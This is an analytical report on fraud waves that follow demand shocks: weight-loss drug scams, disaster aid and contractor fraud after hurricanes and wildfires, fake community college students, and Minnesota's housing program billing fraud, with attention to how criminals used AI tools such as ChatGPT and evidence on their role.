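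AI seems to have played little part in the wave that McAfee counted in early 2024. The company's description of those scams doesn't mention criminals using AI, and it advises readers to look for poor design and bad grammar. In June of that year, the Los Angeles Times said only that scammers "may" use AI to make before-and-after pictures. By the late 2025 surge, warnings routinely mentioned AI. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes and Better Business Bureau Warn Arizonans About Weight Loss* attributes a growing wave of these scams to AI. Scammers' use of AI and people's readiness to suspect it had probably both increased. Older signs of fraud hadn't disappeared, and in June 2026 the FDA (2026) still told buyers to check labels for spelling mistakes.

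AI may also have affected which products scammers chose. A fake pharmacy offering Ozempic can rely on a well-known name, but the seller of an unknown supplement needs another source of credibility, so cheaper fake endorsements help that seller more. This could explain why so many of the late 2025 complaints were about supplements, but the BBB's evidence doesn't establish it.

### Scarcity, price or popularity

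Some people turned to unusual sellers because they couldn't find the drug. A woman with diabetes told McAfee that she started Ozempic in February 2023 and couldn't find it anywhere for about six weeks around September. She bought a pen through a coworker for slightly more than usual. The pen contained insulin, which could have killed her.

Her case isn't typical, since most of the offers in the sources promised a low price or no prescription. The three pen sellers in the test purchases charged $150 to $190 per pen before shipping, far below the usual price. McAfee's head of threat research told the Los Angeles Times that victims were typically people who couldn't get a prescription or who had one but couldn't fill it locally. A recovery in supply helps only the second group, and it doesn't help people who can't afford the drug.

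A scammer who never ships anything can quote any price that attracts customers, so the discounts in weight-loss drug scams don't prove that buyers were mainly worried about cost. In 2020, when disinfectant was hard to find, fake Clorox and Lysol shops also offered discounts.

Gaps in insurance coverage could plausibly keep the trade going after the shortage ends. Fong (2026), in *Better Business Bureau*, reports that people search for deals online because their insurance may not cover the drugs. The National Consumers League's *Compounding Counterfeits and Confusion* (2025) similarly reports that compounded versions became a lucrative business partly because people without coverage wanted something cheaper.

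Ending the shortage may have made things worse for these buyers, because it withdrew permission for many of the cheaper copies. The timing fits, since the grace periods expired between March and May 2025, the FDA issued its alert about fraudulent versions in August, and the BBB's surge came late in the year. But some large compounders kept producing copies until spring 2026, so it's unclear how many people lost their source in 2025.

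Liraglutide, a drug from the same family, was still in shortage when the semaglutide shortage ended. The FDA has approved it for weight loss as Saxenda, and listed three of its five versions as having limited availability in February 2025. Yet the federal fraud warnings from that year focus on semaglutide and tirzepatide. If scarcity alone attracted fraud, liraglutide should have been an obvious target. This comparison is weak because both McAfee and Ashraf et al. looked only for semaglutide products and would have missed a wave of liraglutide scams.

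The experimental drug retatrutide is a more extreme case. The FDA hasn't approved it for any use, so it has never had a normal price, insurance coverage or a place on the shortage list. Vendors sell it anyway, and the FDA has warned companies that labeled it "for research purposes" while giving consumers dosing instructions. Its reputation was enough to create a market without an official shortage, although scarcity in the broad sense still plays a part because people have no legal way to buy it.

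Ashraf and colleagues compare semaglutide to erectile dysfunction drugs, which became a mainstay of illegal online pharmacies more than two decades ago. The illegal market for those drugs has lasted too long to depend on a temporary shortage.

Popularity therefore looks like the main reason for the fraud, because it supplies the buyers. *GLP-1 scams* (McKinney, 2026) cites a figure from the health research group KFF that at least one in eight US adults has taken a GLP-1 drug. High prices, missing insurance coverage and prescription rules push some buyers away from ordinary pharmacies, as shortages also did until supply recovered. Measuring how much each factor contributed would require complaint counts from places with different prices or insurance rules.

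Anyone using the shortage list to predict fraud would have dropped the warning in February 2025, months before the BBB's surge. Britain's pharmacy regulator instead responded to the launch of a semaglutide pill, starting a campaign about fake online pharmacies on July 9, 2026 (Bone, 2026, *GPhC launches campaign on risk of fake online pharmacies*). That spring, the Partnership for Safe Medicines had also warned that new GLP-1 pills might lead to another wave of counterfeits.

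## Hurricanes and wildfires

A hurricane or wildfire can create three new kinds of demand within days, whereas demand for weight-loss drugs built up over years. People elsewhere want to donate, survivors apply for aid, and owners need someone to repair or rebuild their homes.

After a disaster, scammers set up fake charities to collect donations, often copying the name or website of a real charity. These scams probably peak before aid fraud does, while the disaster is still in the news. False claims for government aid can start as soon as applications open. Some claimants invent a damaged home, while others apply in the name of a real survivor, who then learns that someone else has already collected the money.

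Repairs attract contractors who take a deposit and do little or no work. Disasters often sharply increase demand for contractors, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, and that demand lasts as long as the rebuilding does. GAO's *Disaster Assistance Scams* (2026) reports, citing a state emergency office, that repairs can take two to three years after a fire but usually go faster after floods.

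GAO describes two Florida cases that show contractor fraud can happen months after a hurricane. Hurricane Ian hit the state in September 2022. Between January and April 2023, an unlicensed contractor in Sarasota County signed more than 38 contracts, took deposits of $1,500 to $15,000, and never started the work. In January 2024, over 15 months after the storm, another took more than $100,000 from seven people.

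*Fraud in disaster* (Aguirre and Lane, 2019) looked for a similar pattern in federal cases from Hurricane Katrina and the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. It found that fraud starts in the earliest phase of a disaster and that costlier crimes become more likely as time passes. However, it measured the time from the disaster to the arrest. A complicated fraud takes longer to investigate than a false claim for $2,000, so the same pattern could appear even if all the crimes happened in the same week.

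### False claims after Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005, and Hurricane Rita followed in September. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent many households $2,000 in "expedited assistance" before confirming their identities or losses. Later payments for rent, repairs and belongings could bring a household's total to $26,200. By mid-February 2006, FEMA had paid about $6.3 billion.

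In their GAO testimony, *Hurricanes Katrina And Rita Disaster Relief*, Kutz and Ryan (2006) estimated how much of this relief money went to people with invalid applications. Their team drew a random sample of 250 of the 2.6 million payments and dropped three that the government had already recovered. They visited the addresses, talked to residents and neighbors, and checked Social Security records. Of the remaining 247 payments, 39 (16%) failed, which implies about $1 billion in invalid payments overall, with a 95% confidence interval of $600 million to $1.4 billion.

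In 26 of the 39 cases, the applicant hadn't been living at the damaged address. Another 12 payments were for duplicate applications. Walter Green, then director of the National Center for Disaster Fraud, similarly told Insurance Journal (2014) that a typical false claimant never lived in the damaged home and has filed several claims under other names.

Kutz and Ryan call the payments "improper and potentially fraudulent", so the $1 billion may include honest mistakes, such as claims by relatives who didn't know that a household could claim only once. But Kutz and Ryan didn't check whether insurance had already covered a loss, or whether there had been any damage. One person in the sample told them the hurricane had caused him no damage, and they still counted his $2,000 payment as valid.

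The failure rate is close to GAO's later estimate of 11% to 15% for pandemic unemployment benefits, though that estimate covers only fraud. Aguirre and Lane give a much higher figure for Katrina, saying FEMA had lost $6 billion to crime by 2005. That can't be right, because it's nearly everything the program had paid out for both hurricanes by the following February.

The sample doesn't support blaming the failures on how quickly FEMA paid the first $2,000. At $2,000 each, the $2.3 billion in expedited assistance comes to about 1.15 million payments, or 44% of the total. These payments also accounted for 44% of the failures (17 of 39), so they were no more likely to fail than the later payments, which FEMA said were subject to much stricter requirements. With so few failures, a moderate difference could go undetected, but the stricter requirements can't have stopped much. A false application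 that got through at the start could go on to collect money for rent and furniture.

GAO's undercover investigators falsely claimed that Hurricane Katrina had damaged a home on an empty lot. FEMA confirmed the damage from mapping data, without a visit, but couldn't confirm that the applicant had lived there. The investigators sent a fake driver's license, and FEMA sent them $2,358 for rent. A Small Business Administration inspector then reported that the property didn't exist. FEMA sent another check anyway, bringing the total to nearly $6,000.

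Applying by phone was especially easy because FEMA didn't independently verify callers' identities, according to Insurance Journal (2006). FEMA's software often flagged suspicious applications, but Kutz and Ryan found that its procedures for stopping duplicates didn't work. One person used 13 Social Security numbers to collect 26 payments totaling $139,000. More than 1,000 applications used the names and Social Security numbers of prison inmates, some of whom had called from prison. In December 2006, GAO reported that FEMA was still losing tens of millions of dollars, including $17 million in improper rental assistance.

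### The National Center for Disaster Fraud

Ten days after Katrina's landfall, the US attorney general set up a task force to prosecute fraud related to the hurricane. Its command center in Baton Rouge took complaints from the public and passed them to the right agency. In early 2008 the command center became the National Center for Disaster Fraud, which covered disasters of all kinds.

By September 2010, federal prosecutors had charged 1,360 people with fraud related to Hurricanes Katrina, Rita or Wilma, according to the Department of Justice's *Fifth Anniversary Report to the Attorney General* (2010). Most of the cases involved false claims for aid from FEMA or the Red Cross. One Alabama woman filed 28 claims and collected more than $267,000, though her home was undamaged. American City & County's *Task Force Report* shows that only about 400 of the defendants had been charged within a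 year of Katrina, so prosecutions are a poor guide to when the fraud peaked. A dedicated task force will also bring more charges for the same amount of fraud.

Complaints arrive sooner than charges. The center's running total appears on Department of Justice web pages and in reports by Insurance Journal (2016) and The Washington Times (2017):

| Date | Complaints since 2005 |
|---|---|
| September 2010 | more than 39,000 |
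| October 2016 | more than 68,000 |
| September 2017 | more than 70,000 |
| January 2019 | more than 92,000 |
| March 2026 | more than 220,000 |

Total complaints grew by roughly 2,000 in the 11 months before mid-September 2017, then by about 22,000 in the next 16 months. The second period began just after Hurricanes Harvey and Irma and included other disasters, such as Hurricane Michael. Even allowing for rounding, the monthly average rose sharply, from around 180 to nearly 1,400. This is some of the best evidence that fraud rises after major storms, but more people also apply for aid then, so complaints would rise even if the share of false claims stayed the same.

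Most of those complaints came slowly. The center had received only 400 about Harvey and Irma by mid-September 2017. By 2014 it had received more than 30,000 about Katrina alone, and they were still coming in. The growth in complaints after 2019 is weak evidence about storm fraud, because the center also took complaints about pandemic fraud.

For 2023 and 2024, GAO counted the complaints about natural disasters that the center had referred to other agencies for investigation. They included 2,167 about identity theft, 120 about home repairs, 90 about insurance, 68 about government imposters and 63 about charities. Complaints can fall into more than one category, and the staff who sorted them had no precise definitions to follow.

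Charity scams are probably underreported, so a low number of reports would not mean that they are rare. Someone who gives $50 to a fake charity expects nothing in return and may never learn that it was fake. Victims of other disaster fraud are more likely to find out. A survivor whose identity was stolen learns of it when FEMA turns down their own application, and a homeowner cheated by a roofing contractor can see that the roof still leaks.

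The Department of Justice's *National Center for Disaster Fraud (NCDF)* page has directed people to about ten separate agencies since the center closed on March 31, 2026. Totaling fraud reports for a hurricane or fire since then would require combining these agencies' data, which, GAO notes, don't usually record whether a scam was related to disaster aid.

### Phishing after Hurricane Harvey

For *Phishing During and After Disaster*, Verma, Crane and Gnawali (2018) surveyed people at the University of Houston after Hurricane Harvey flooded the city in August 2017. They emailed a questionnaire to everyone at the university that autumn, and 319 people answered it in November and December.

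Most of them (63%) had received no spam about the hurricane. About 7% said they got some during the storm, and 24% got some afterward. Of the 273 people who answered a question about types of attack, 56% had noticed more requests for donations. That is about 50 more people than had received hurricane spam during or after the storm, so some of the requests were probably genuine appeals.

Twenty of 317 people (6.3%) had clicked a link or opened an attachment that they would normally have left alone. The rate was 10.1% among those who received hurricane spam during or after the storm and 4.9% among the others. The researchers report that this difference is statistically significant (p < 0.044), but they used a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test on the same data gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

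The researchers also didn't ask whether the unusual click led to a scam or whether anyone lost money. Someone who had never dealt with FEMA might well open an unfamiliar but genuine email about aid. Respondents had chosen to take part, and there was no comparison group from a city that Harvey missed. The University of Houston's *Phishing Attempts After Harvey* described the result as a 6.3% increase in susceptibility, but there was no earlier rate to compare it with.

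The study is therefore decent evidence that people receive themed spam after a hurricane and that a few of them behave less carefully. It doesn't show that phishing increased, since people may have received just as much spam about other topics before the storm.

### Helene, Milton and the Los Angeles fires

Hurricanes Helene and Milton hit the southeastern United States two weeks apart in autumn 2024. GAO's complaint figures cover that period but don't separate complaints by storm.

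The most detailed counts are of price gouging. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Provides Update on Price Gouging After Hurricane Helene* (2024) reports 64 complaints by Monday, September 30, mostly about hotels, groceries and fuel. By Friday there were more than 200, according to the student newspaper Old Gold & Black. More Perfect Union's *Helene and Milton Show the Reality of Disaster Price Gouging* reports at least 415 complaints in South Carolina. These complaints are better evidence of scarcity than of fraud, because a customer who pays too much for gasoline still gets the gasoline.

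Surveys suggest that scam attempts are very common after disasters. The Census Bureau estimated in the summer of 2024, before Helene, that 62–77% of adults whom a disaster had displaced in the past year encountered a possible scam offer within a month. The survey's response rate was only 6.5%. In a Harris Poll from June 2025, 37% reported scams or other fraud after a disaster, but the poll counted price gouging as fraud and didn't use a random sample. Neither figure comes with a comparable one for people who hadn't been through a disaster, many of whom also get scam offers every month.

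The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 may lead to contractor fraud for years. If rebuilding takes two to three years, as the state emergency office told GAO, demand for contractors will last until at least early 2027. GAO reports that survivors had received more than $162 million in federal aid by December 2025, but it does not estimate how much went to false claims.

An earlier California case shows that professionals can be victims too. After the state's 2018 wildfires, a man using another contractor's license number got work from a construction company that was rebuilding houses. The company fired him for shoddy work but never got back the $17,000 it had paid him. He was sentenced to seven years and eight months in prison.

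Cases like this one are the easiest to prosecute, because the offender is local and has met the victim. State officials told GAO that they weren't equipped to pursue sophisticated scams run from abroad. One attorney general's office added that an investigation can cost more than the victims lost. Prosecuted cases therefore overrepresent fraud by contractors and aid claimants and include few fake websites.

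### Relief announcements in Kerr County

*Exploiting Disaster* (Cook, 2025), a more recent source, appears to show fraud rising within days of a disaster. Cook tracked attempted identity fraud in Kerr County, Texas, for three months after a flood devastated the county on July 4, 2025. He works for Socure, which sells identity checks to banks and government agencies and could see applications made in the names of county residents.

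According to Cook, fraud attempts doubled after the government announced relief, returned to normal by late August, and more than doubled again in mid-September, when the government extended the deadlines. After the flood, 28.8% of attempts were aimed at disaster relief. One phone number appeared on 987 applications, which used 207 fake identities in 25 states. If these figures are right, at least one established group had added Kerr County to its targets.

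The report dates the first relief announcements to July 6–7 in one place, but its timeline has FEMA announcing aid on July 9, too late to have prompted an increase on July 7. The report also gives the normal rate of identity fraud as 0.4%, 1–3% and 7.4% in different places.

Socure had stepped up its monitoring because it expected fraud, which may have led it to find more. The rate could also have risen because flooded residents were filing fewer ordinary applications for credit cards and bank accounts. Cook doesn't compare Kerr County with a similar county that didn't flood, which would have helped rule this out.

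### AI images and fake donation pages

An AI-generated image of a disaster becomes part of a fraud when somebody uses it to get money or personal data. Such an image can also mislead millions of people without costing any of them money.

GAO describes a confirmed attempt to take money with the help of an AI image. A state attorney general's office found fake copies of the state's emergency website, which someone had set up from abroad. Some showed an AI image of the US vice president with a donation link. The office had the sites taken down and didn't know of anyone who had donated. GAO doesn't say which disaster the sites referred to.

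Cook says that fraudsters increasingly use AI and deepfakes to help create false identities, but doesn't identify any Kerr County application that involved them. Fraudsters could already forge documents without AI, as the made-up driver's license after Katrina shows. AI may make more difference to fake charities, because official advice still lists poor spelling, bad grammar and basic design as warning signs, and a scammer with a chatbot can easily avoid all three.

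Counting suspicious websites would be one way to measure these scams. Mia, Pritom and colleagues (2025) observed in *Characterizing Event-themed Malicious Web Campaigns* that disasters and wars coincide with a burst of new websites named after the event. However, their data are about the war in Ukraine, and they point out that very few malicious sites are caught early in an event. A count of new sites would also include those set up by real charities and volunteers.

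### Comparing struck and spared areas

Official warnings don't show whether disasters increase fraud, because agencies issue them routinely. CISA's *Potential Hurricane Harvey Phishing Scams* (2017) came out on August 28, while Houston was still flooding, and gave no figures. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Warn Consumers* (2024) came out before the hurricane it was about arrived.

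A better test would compare areas that a storm hit with similar areas it missed, before and after the storm. *Keeping in Place After the Storm* (2025) uses such a comparison to study evictions and payday loans in Florida, and Edmiston, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, compares credit scores at different distances from a hurricane's path. Nobody seems to have done the same for scams or false aid claims.

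The closest study is about corrupt officials. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Bad weather creates perfect storm for dirty politicians*, Leeson and Sobel found more corruption convictions in states that received more disaster relief and took this as evidence that the money corrupts. In *Don't Blame the Weather*, Cordis and Milyo (2015) got the same result with the same data for 1990–1999, but those data apparently included many postal workers convicted of crimes such as stealing mail. The link disappeared when they used a more detailed database for 1986–2008 and counted only FEMA, state and local officials. They also found no spike in convictions after Katrina in the five states that had received the most aid per person.

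This is a good reason not to assume that relief money always leads to crime, but it has little bearing on the fraud that followed Katrina, because most of the people charged were ordinary claimants.

Comparing struck and spared areas would also miss some disaster fraud. Donors to a fake charity can live anywhere, and so can people who file false claims. Prosecutors brought the Katrina cases in 47 federal districts across the country, and one person who collected rent money for a supposed home in a New Orleans cemetery had been living in West Virginia. The comparison would work best for contractor fraud, because the victim's house has to be in the storm-damaged area.

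## Fake students and invented clients in public programs

Student aid and public health insurance pay out money every year, with or without a disaster. Since 2020, both have had waves of fraud in which officials say fraudsters used AI. Fraudsters enroll fake students at US colleges, mostly online and at community colleges, to collect financial aid. In Minnesota, companies billed the state for helping people find housing when they had provided little or no help.

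### How a fake student gets paid

Community colleges admit almost anyone who applies, so a fake applicant doesn't need good grades or references. In California, nearly every student starts by applying through the same website. According to El Observador's *CA community colleges lose millions to financial aid fraud*, when classes moved online during the pandemic, colleges found it difficult to make students collect their aid checks in person.

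Tuition at these colleges is low, so grants often exceed the fees. The college pays the remainder to the student for books and living costs, and fraudsters want this cash. According to the U.S. Department of Education, the government had required identity verification from less than 1% of students. The department blames the previous administration for this, so it has a political reason to stress the figure.

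A fake student has to pass for a real one until the financial aid arrives. The defenses of the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office, which oversees the state's 116 colleges, include attendance checks by instructors. But attending an online class may involve little more than handing in work.

Federal student aid and open admission are both decades old, but in 2020 many more students could go from application to payment without meeting anyone from the college. The fraud therefore looks like a response to the lack of in-person checks, and it didn't need a surge in demand from real students. The fraud may even have caused scarcity, since students complain that fake ones take places in classes they need to graduate.

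### One applicant in three

| Period | Share of California applicants judged false | Aid reported lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 20% | No figure |
| January 2024 | about 25% | No figure |
| All of 2024 | at least 31% | $11.1 million |
| Spring 2025 | 34% | $6.5 million (January–March) |
| Spring 2026 | No figure | about $1.8 million |

Some colleges had far more fake applicants than the average. LAist reports that the Los Rios district, around Sacramento, suspected fraud in 64% of its applications in early 2025, even though the state had already filtered them. But a rising share of suspected fraud may also mean that colleges have become better at spotting it.

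Most false applications earn fraudsters nothing. An Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025) counted 1.2 million of them in 2024, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrollments. Colleges couldn't recover $11.1 million, or about $50 per suspected fake enrollment.

The losses are also small relative to the program. Shasta Scout's *Fake student aid* reports that over 12 months, colleges gave fake students more than $10 million in federal money and $3 million in state money, out of about $3.2 billion in aid. That is 0.4% of the aid, compared with GAO's estimate of 11% to 15% for pandemic unemployment benefits. The true rate is higher, because colleges can report only the fraud they detect.

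Reported losses fell by 72% between early 2025 and spring 2026, according to figures in HSJ Chronicle's *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid*. The 2026 figure may still rise. An early count of federal losses for the first months of 2025 was just over $3 million, but the later figure for January to March was $5.6 million. If the spring 2026 count of $1.5 million in federal aid grows by the same proportion, it will reach $2.8 million, still half of the 2025 figure.

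### The billion dollars that nobody stole

In summer 2025, the Education Department introduced an identity check that affected about 125,000 first-time applicants. It planned to flag about 300,000 applications for the fall, Diya TV reports. In December, the department announced that its controls had prevented $1 billion in fraud since January.

That $1 billion is far more than any documented loss, and about 90 times what California's community colleges lost in 2024. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the department introduced the checks after finding nearly $90 million in fraud, including $30 million in loans to dead people.

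Spread over the 425,000 applicants in the two rounds of checks, the figure comes to about $2,350 per fake applicant if all of them were fake, or $4,700 if half were. Both are realistic amounts of aid for one student, so the figure is possible. But an estimate of prevented fraud depends on how many of the blocked applicants would have been paid, and in California fewer than one false application in five even led to an enrollment. A real student who gives up when asked for documents can also be mistaken for a caught fraudster.

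California's losses fell after the federal checks began, so the checks may have helped, but the colleges were also tightening their own controls. Many had adopted AI software that looks for patterns across applications, which officials expected to reduce losses (LAist), and the colleges' governing board voted to require identity verification from all students (KEYT). It's impossible to say how much each measure contributed. The California State Auditor has set out to examine whether the colleges' tools reduced fake enrollments and whether they might keep out real students.

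### Bots and coursework

Much of the evidence for AI in student aid fraud is evidence of automation, and a program that fills in forms doesn't need generative AI. The Education Department blames "AI bots pretending to be students", and $40 million of the $90 million it found went to companies that used bots in this way. But California's colleges already suspected a fifth of their applicants of fraud in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

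The evidence about coursework is more specific but anecdotal. Shasta Scout reports claims that scammers increasingly use tools such as ChatGPT to pose as students in class. There seems to be no count of the fake students who submitted AI-written work or sent AI-written messages to instructors.

AI would probably still help most with coursework, because so few fake students earn anything. Suppose a successful one collects $2,000 (an invented figure). An average of $50 per enrollment then means only one in 40 gets paid. If each fake student needs two hours of coursework, a fraudster who values their time at $15 an hour spends $1,200 on labor for every success. A chatbot could eliminate most of that cost. A crew that pays its workers $2 an hour would save at most $160, so AI may make more difference to small operators here than to large ones.

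### Minnesota's forecast

Minnesota launched Housing Stabilization Services in July 2020. The program used Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to pay companies for helping people with disabilities find and keep housing, but it didn't cover rent.

Officials used an annual count of homeless people to estimate that about 8,000 people would use the service, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *What went wrong with Minnesota’s ‘groundbreaking’ program to fight homelessness?* (2025). They predicted it would cost $2.6 million a year. Negotiations with the federal government then extended eligibility to people leaving institutions, jail and prison.

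The table combines prosecutors' spending figures with the number of clients reported by the Minnesota House Fraud Prevention and State Agency Oversight Committee:

| Year | Spending | Clients | Spending per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | $2.6 million | 8,000 | $325 |
| 2021 | $21 million | 8,300 | $2,530 |
| 2022 | $42 million | 14,200 | $2,960 |
| 2023 | $74 million | 16,900 | $4,380 |
| 2024 | $104 million | 21,300 | $4,880 |

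In 2021 the number of clients almost exactly matched the forecast, but spending was eight times the forecast of $2.6 million. Wider eligibility can't explain the extra spending, because it would have added clients. Even if the $2.6 million was only the state's share and the federal government was expected to pay the other 60%, the total forecast would have been $6.5 million, less than a third of what the program spent.

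Some of the later rise in spending per client may not reflect fraud, since people who joined partway through 2021 had fewer months of service that year. But the program was easy to cheat. Companies paid a fee, took an online class and signed a statement that they met the requirements, much as applicants for pandemic benefits had self-certified in 2020. They didn't have to submit notes on their work to get paid. By 2024 the state was paying more than 700 companies.

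### The charges and the visitors from Philadelphia

Federal prosecutors charged eight people in September 2025, five more that December and another eight in May 2026. The clients were usually real people, whose names providers got from places such as addiction treatment centers, but the providers billed for meetings that never happened. One woman said she had received only a vacuum cleaner, while the company billed $2,000 for services to her. Another provider claimed to have personally worked more than 3,600 billable hours in 2024, almost ten hours a day, every day of the year. He flew to Amsterdam after investigators subpoenaed his records, and hadn't returned when prosecutors announced the charges.

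Two of the defendants, Anthony Jefferson and Lester Brown, lived in Philadelphia. According to the IRS's *Six additional defendants charged, one defendant pleads guilty in ongoing fraud schemes* (2025), they had heard that the program was a good way to make money and had no other connection to Minnesota. They registered companies there, flew in repeatedly, and recruited clients at shelters and subsidized housing as "The Housing Guys". They billed about $3.5 million for some 230 people. Sahan Journal reports that prosecutor Joe Thompson called this "fraud tourism".

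The U.S. Department of Justice's *2026 Minnesota Medicaid and Benefits Fraud Takedown* (2026) lists three more Philadelphia residents, whose companies received about $8.7 million from the program. Jefferson and Brown had decided to enroll with three associates, who may be the same people, though the charges don't establish that. As with the pandemic business loans, word of an easy program seems to have spread among people who knew each other.

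The companies in these three rounds of charges received about $30 million, some of it for real work. That is roughly 9% of the $339 million the state spent on the program. The five people from Philadelphia account for about 40% of the $30 million, so a few outsiders can account for a large share of the money when nobody limits what a new provider can bill.

How much of the remaining money was stolen is disputed. The House committee, whose report is openly hostile to the state's Democratic governor, concluded that nearly all the activity was fraudulent. It cites the $88 million that had gone to 77 providers whose payments the state suspended by August 2025, and calls this the overwhelming majority of the program's payments, but it is about a quarter. The state later stopped paying 115 providers, which had billed $100 million, but a suspension requires only a credible allegation.

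Cases are still moving through the courts. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Minnesota Medicaid fraud*, reports that another two men who took more than $500,000 pleaded guilty in October. That month prosecutors also charged, convicted or obtained sentences for 13 people in Minnesota in cases involving Medicaid and food aid, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *DOJ’s Fraud Division and the U.S. Attorney’s Office for the District Minnesota* (2026).

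### ChatGPT and the client notes

Jefferson and Brown pleaded guilty in February 2026. When insurers that administered Medicaid for the state asked them to document their claims, they made up emails about clients and used ChatGPT to write fake client notes, according to the IRS's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud* (2026). In July, four men who ran the company Brilliant Minds pleaded guilty to taking about $2.2 million. They too had used ChatGPT to fabricate records after insurers asked for them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud*.

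Both accounts are prosecutors' summaries of court documents in cases that ended in guilty pleas, which makes them much better evidence of AI use than a victim's suspicion or a security company's press release. But they show a fairly narrow use of AI, because in both cases the AI-written records came after the false claims and served to hide them. Prosecutors say the two schemes began in February and April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

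The charges don't show that the other defendants used AI. One owner had his employees write false notes in case of an audit. Another company, Foundation First, produced fake paperwork for other providers. Faladcare, run by a father and son, created records only after an insurer asked to see them, according to FBI search warrants. The December announcement about Jefferson and Brown didn't mention AI either, only fake notes and invented employees, so prosecutors may yet find that some of the other defendants used it.

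AI could weaken the audits meant to catch this fraud, though it doesn't explain why the program attracted it. Suppose an insurer asks for notes on 5,000 claims (another invented figure). At five minutes each, forging them by hand would take more than 400 hours, but a chatbot could draft them in about a day. An auditor who only checks that a plausible note exists for every visit would learn very little. Checks against records the provider doesn't control would still work. For instance, prosecutors allege that one of the Philadelphia defendants billed for in-person help to someone who was in a residential drug treatment program at the time.

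Two cases involving six people show that AI has been used in such schemes, but they don't establish the "burgeoning trend" that the Justice Department describes.

### New money and recruited clients

The Minnesota fraud followed new money with few checks. O'Malley (2026), in *Roadmap to Program Integrity and Fraud Prevention*, a review for the state, blamed a "too trusting mindset" and a system biased toward making payments. People needed the service, and homeless encampments were spreading in the Twin Cities when it began, but there was no sudden shock on the scale of the pandemic layoffs.

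The number of clients grew 2.6-fold between 2021 and 2024, but providers were recruiting them. County employees reported that some companies paid homeless people $50 to fill out the paperwork, and some people didn't know they had been signed up. California's applicant count is also unreliable, because a third of the apparent applicants may be fake. Counts of applications or enrollments in these programs therefore partly measure fraud rather than demand.

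### Whether spending gave a warning

Housing Stabilization Services cost $3.3 million in its first six months, more than the forecast for a full year. By the end of 2021, spending was obviously far above the forecast. The program paid out another $281 million between January 2022 and June 2025, some of it for real help, before the FBI searched the first companies in July 2025. Very few of the warning signs in the earlier cases came with so much lead time.

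State officials had reason not to treat growth as a warning sign, because they wanted these services to grow. Home care is cheaper than nursing homes, and people prefer it. Chen and Nesterak (2026) report in *Minnesota’s spending doubled across 14 Medicaid programs at ‘high risk’ of fraud* that spending across the 14 programs the state later labeled high-risk rose from $2.06 billion in 2021 to $4.32 billion in 2025. Part of that increase came from higher payment rates and a deliberate move away from institutions. A rule that flagged every fast-growing program would have flagged a lot of honest spending.

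Comparing programs didn't help officials spot fraud. A former state official told Chen and Nesterak's news outlet that growth in autism services hadn't seemed alarming because it resembled growth in programs such as Housing Stabilization Services. Prosecutors have since brought fraud cases in both. Percentage growth was also misleading. Spending on the housing program rose 100% in 2022, 76% in 2023 and 41% in 2024, so the growth rate fell each year while the dollar increases stayed large.

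The program was also easy to overlook in the state's budget. The Minnesota Department of Human Services' *February 2023 Forecast* (2023) grouped it with home care and long-term care services in a category expected to cost $5.9 billion in fiscal year 2024. Even at its 2024 spending level, the housing program would have been less than 2% of that. It is not on the forecast's list of noteworthy changes.

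Comparing spending, and especially spending per client, with the original forecast would have given a better signal. Both were far from the forecast by the end of 2021, before Jefferson and Brown had billed anything. The gap couldn't have established fraud, because the forecast may have been bad, but it would have justified visiting some of the companies. An investigator might then have noticed that 22 housing providers shared one building in St. Paul. Those providers took in $8 million between January 2024 and May 2025.

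Specific complaints came after the budget figures but well before the raids. Staff in Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, began hearing concerns in summer 2022 and passed them on informally. In September 2023 a caseworker told the state that Faladcare was falsifying timesheets. The state referred the tip to an insurer and didn't investigate, and the company received more than $700,000 the following year, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota officials alerted to housing fraud two years before indictment* (2025). In March 2024 a county-run insurer reported suspicious bills from the program's largest provider.

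The state's inspector general said officials had avoided cutting off payments during investigations so that suspects wouldn't destroy evidence. In *Program Integrity at DHS*, Harpstead (2025), the head of the human services department, told state senators in January 2025 that rapid growth in the housing program and two similar services had raised anxiety about fraud. Staffing was another constraint, with 91 people in her inspector general's office working on fraud and program integrity, compared with 406 on licensing and background checks. She said the office usually got more investigators only after a major fraud story reached the news.

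## How regularly fraud has followed demand shocks

A mask shortage that lasted a few months, a drug shortage that lasted almost three years and a housing program that kept growing in Minnesota all attracted fraud. Side by side, the five cases have less in common than the idea of a single pattern suggests:

| | Masks and other goods, 2020 | Pandemic benefits and loans | Weight-loss drugs | Hurricanes and wildfires | Student aid and Minnesota housing |
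|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of shock | New virus, closed shops | Mass layoffs, new public money | New use for a diabetes drug | Sudden local damage | Classes move online; new program opens |
| What was scarce | Masks and sanitizer, but not most of the goods people ordered | Nothing that fraudsters offered or claimed | The drugs, and later affordable versions | Contractors, hotel rooms, cash | Housing, but not the money fraudsters claimed |
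| Who lost | Shoppers | Government, and people whose names fraudsters used | Patients and dieters | Donors, survivors, FEMA | Government, and real students and clients |
| Delay from shock to fraud | Weeks | Weeks at most | Unknown | Days for aid claims, months for contractors | Probably months |
| Checks before payment | Few on sellers | Very weak in 2020 | Prescription rules, which illegal sellers ignored | Weak on aid claims | Weak |
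| Role of AI | None known | None known | Probably fake endorsements by late 2025 | One confirmed attempt with an AI image | Fake client notes in two cases |
| Quality of evidence | Good on complaints, poor on how many were fraud | Strong | Weak | Strong on Katrina claims, weak on scams | Strong on individual cases, weak on totals |

Fraud doesn't need scarcity, since nothing comparable to masks or Ozempic was running short in the largest wave, in pandemic benefits. In all these cases, money usually moved before anyone checked the claims behind it. Buyers paid before the parcel arrived, FEMA and the states paid claimants before verifying their claims, and Minnesota didn't ask providers for notes. Most honest online shopping also involves paying first, so this explains where fraud was easy but not why it rose when it did.

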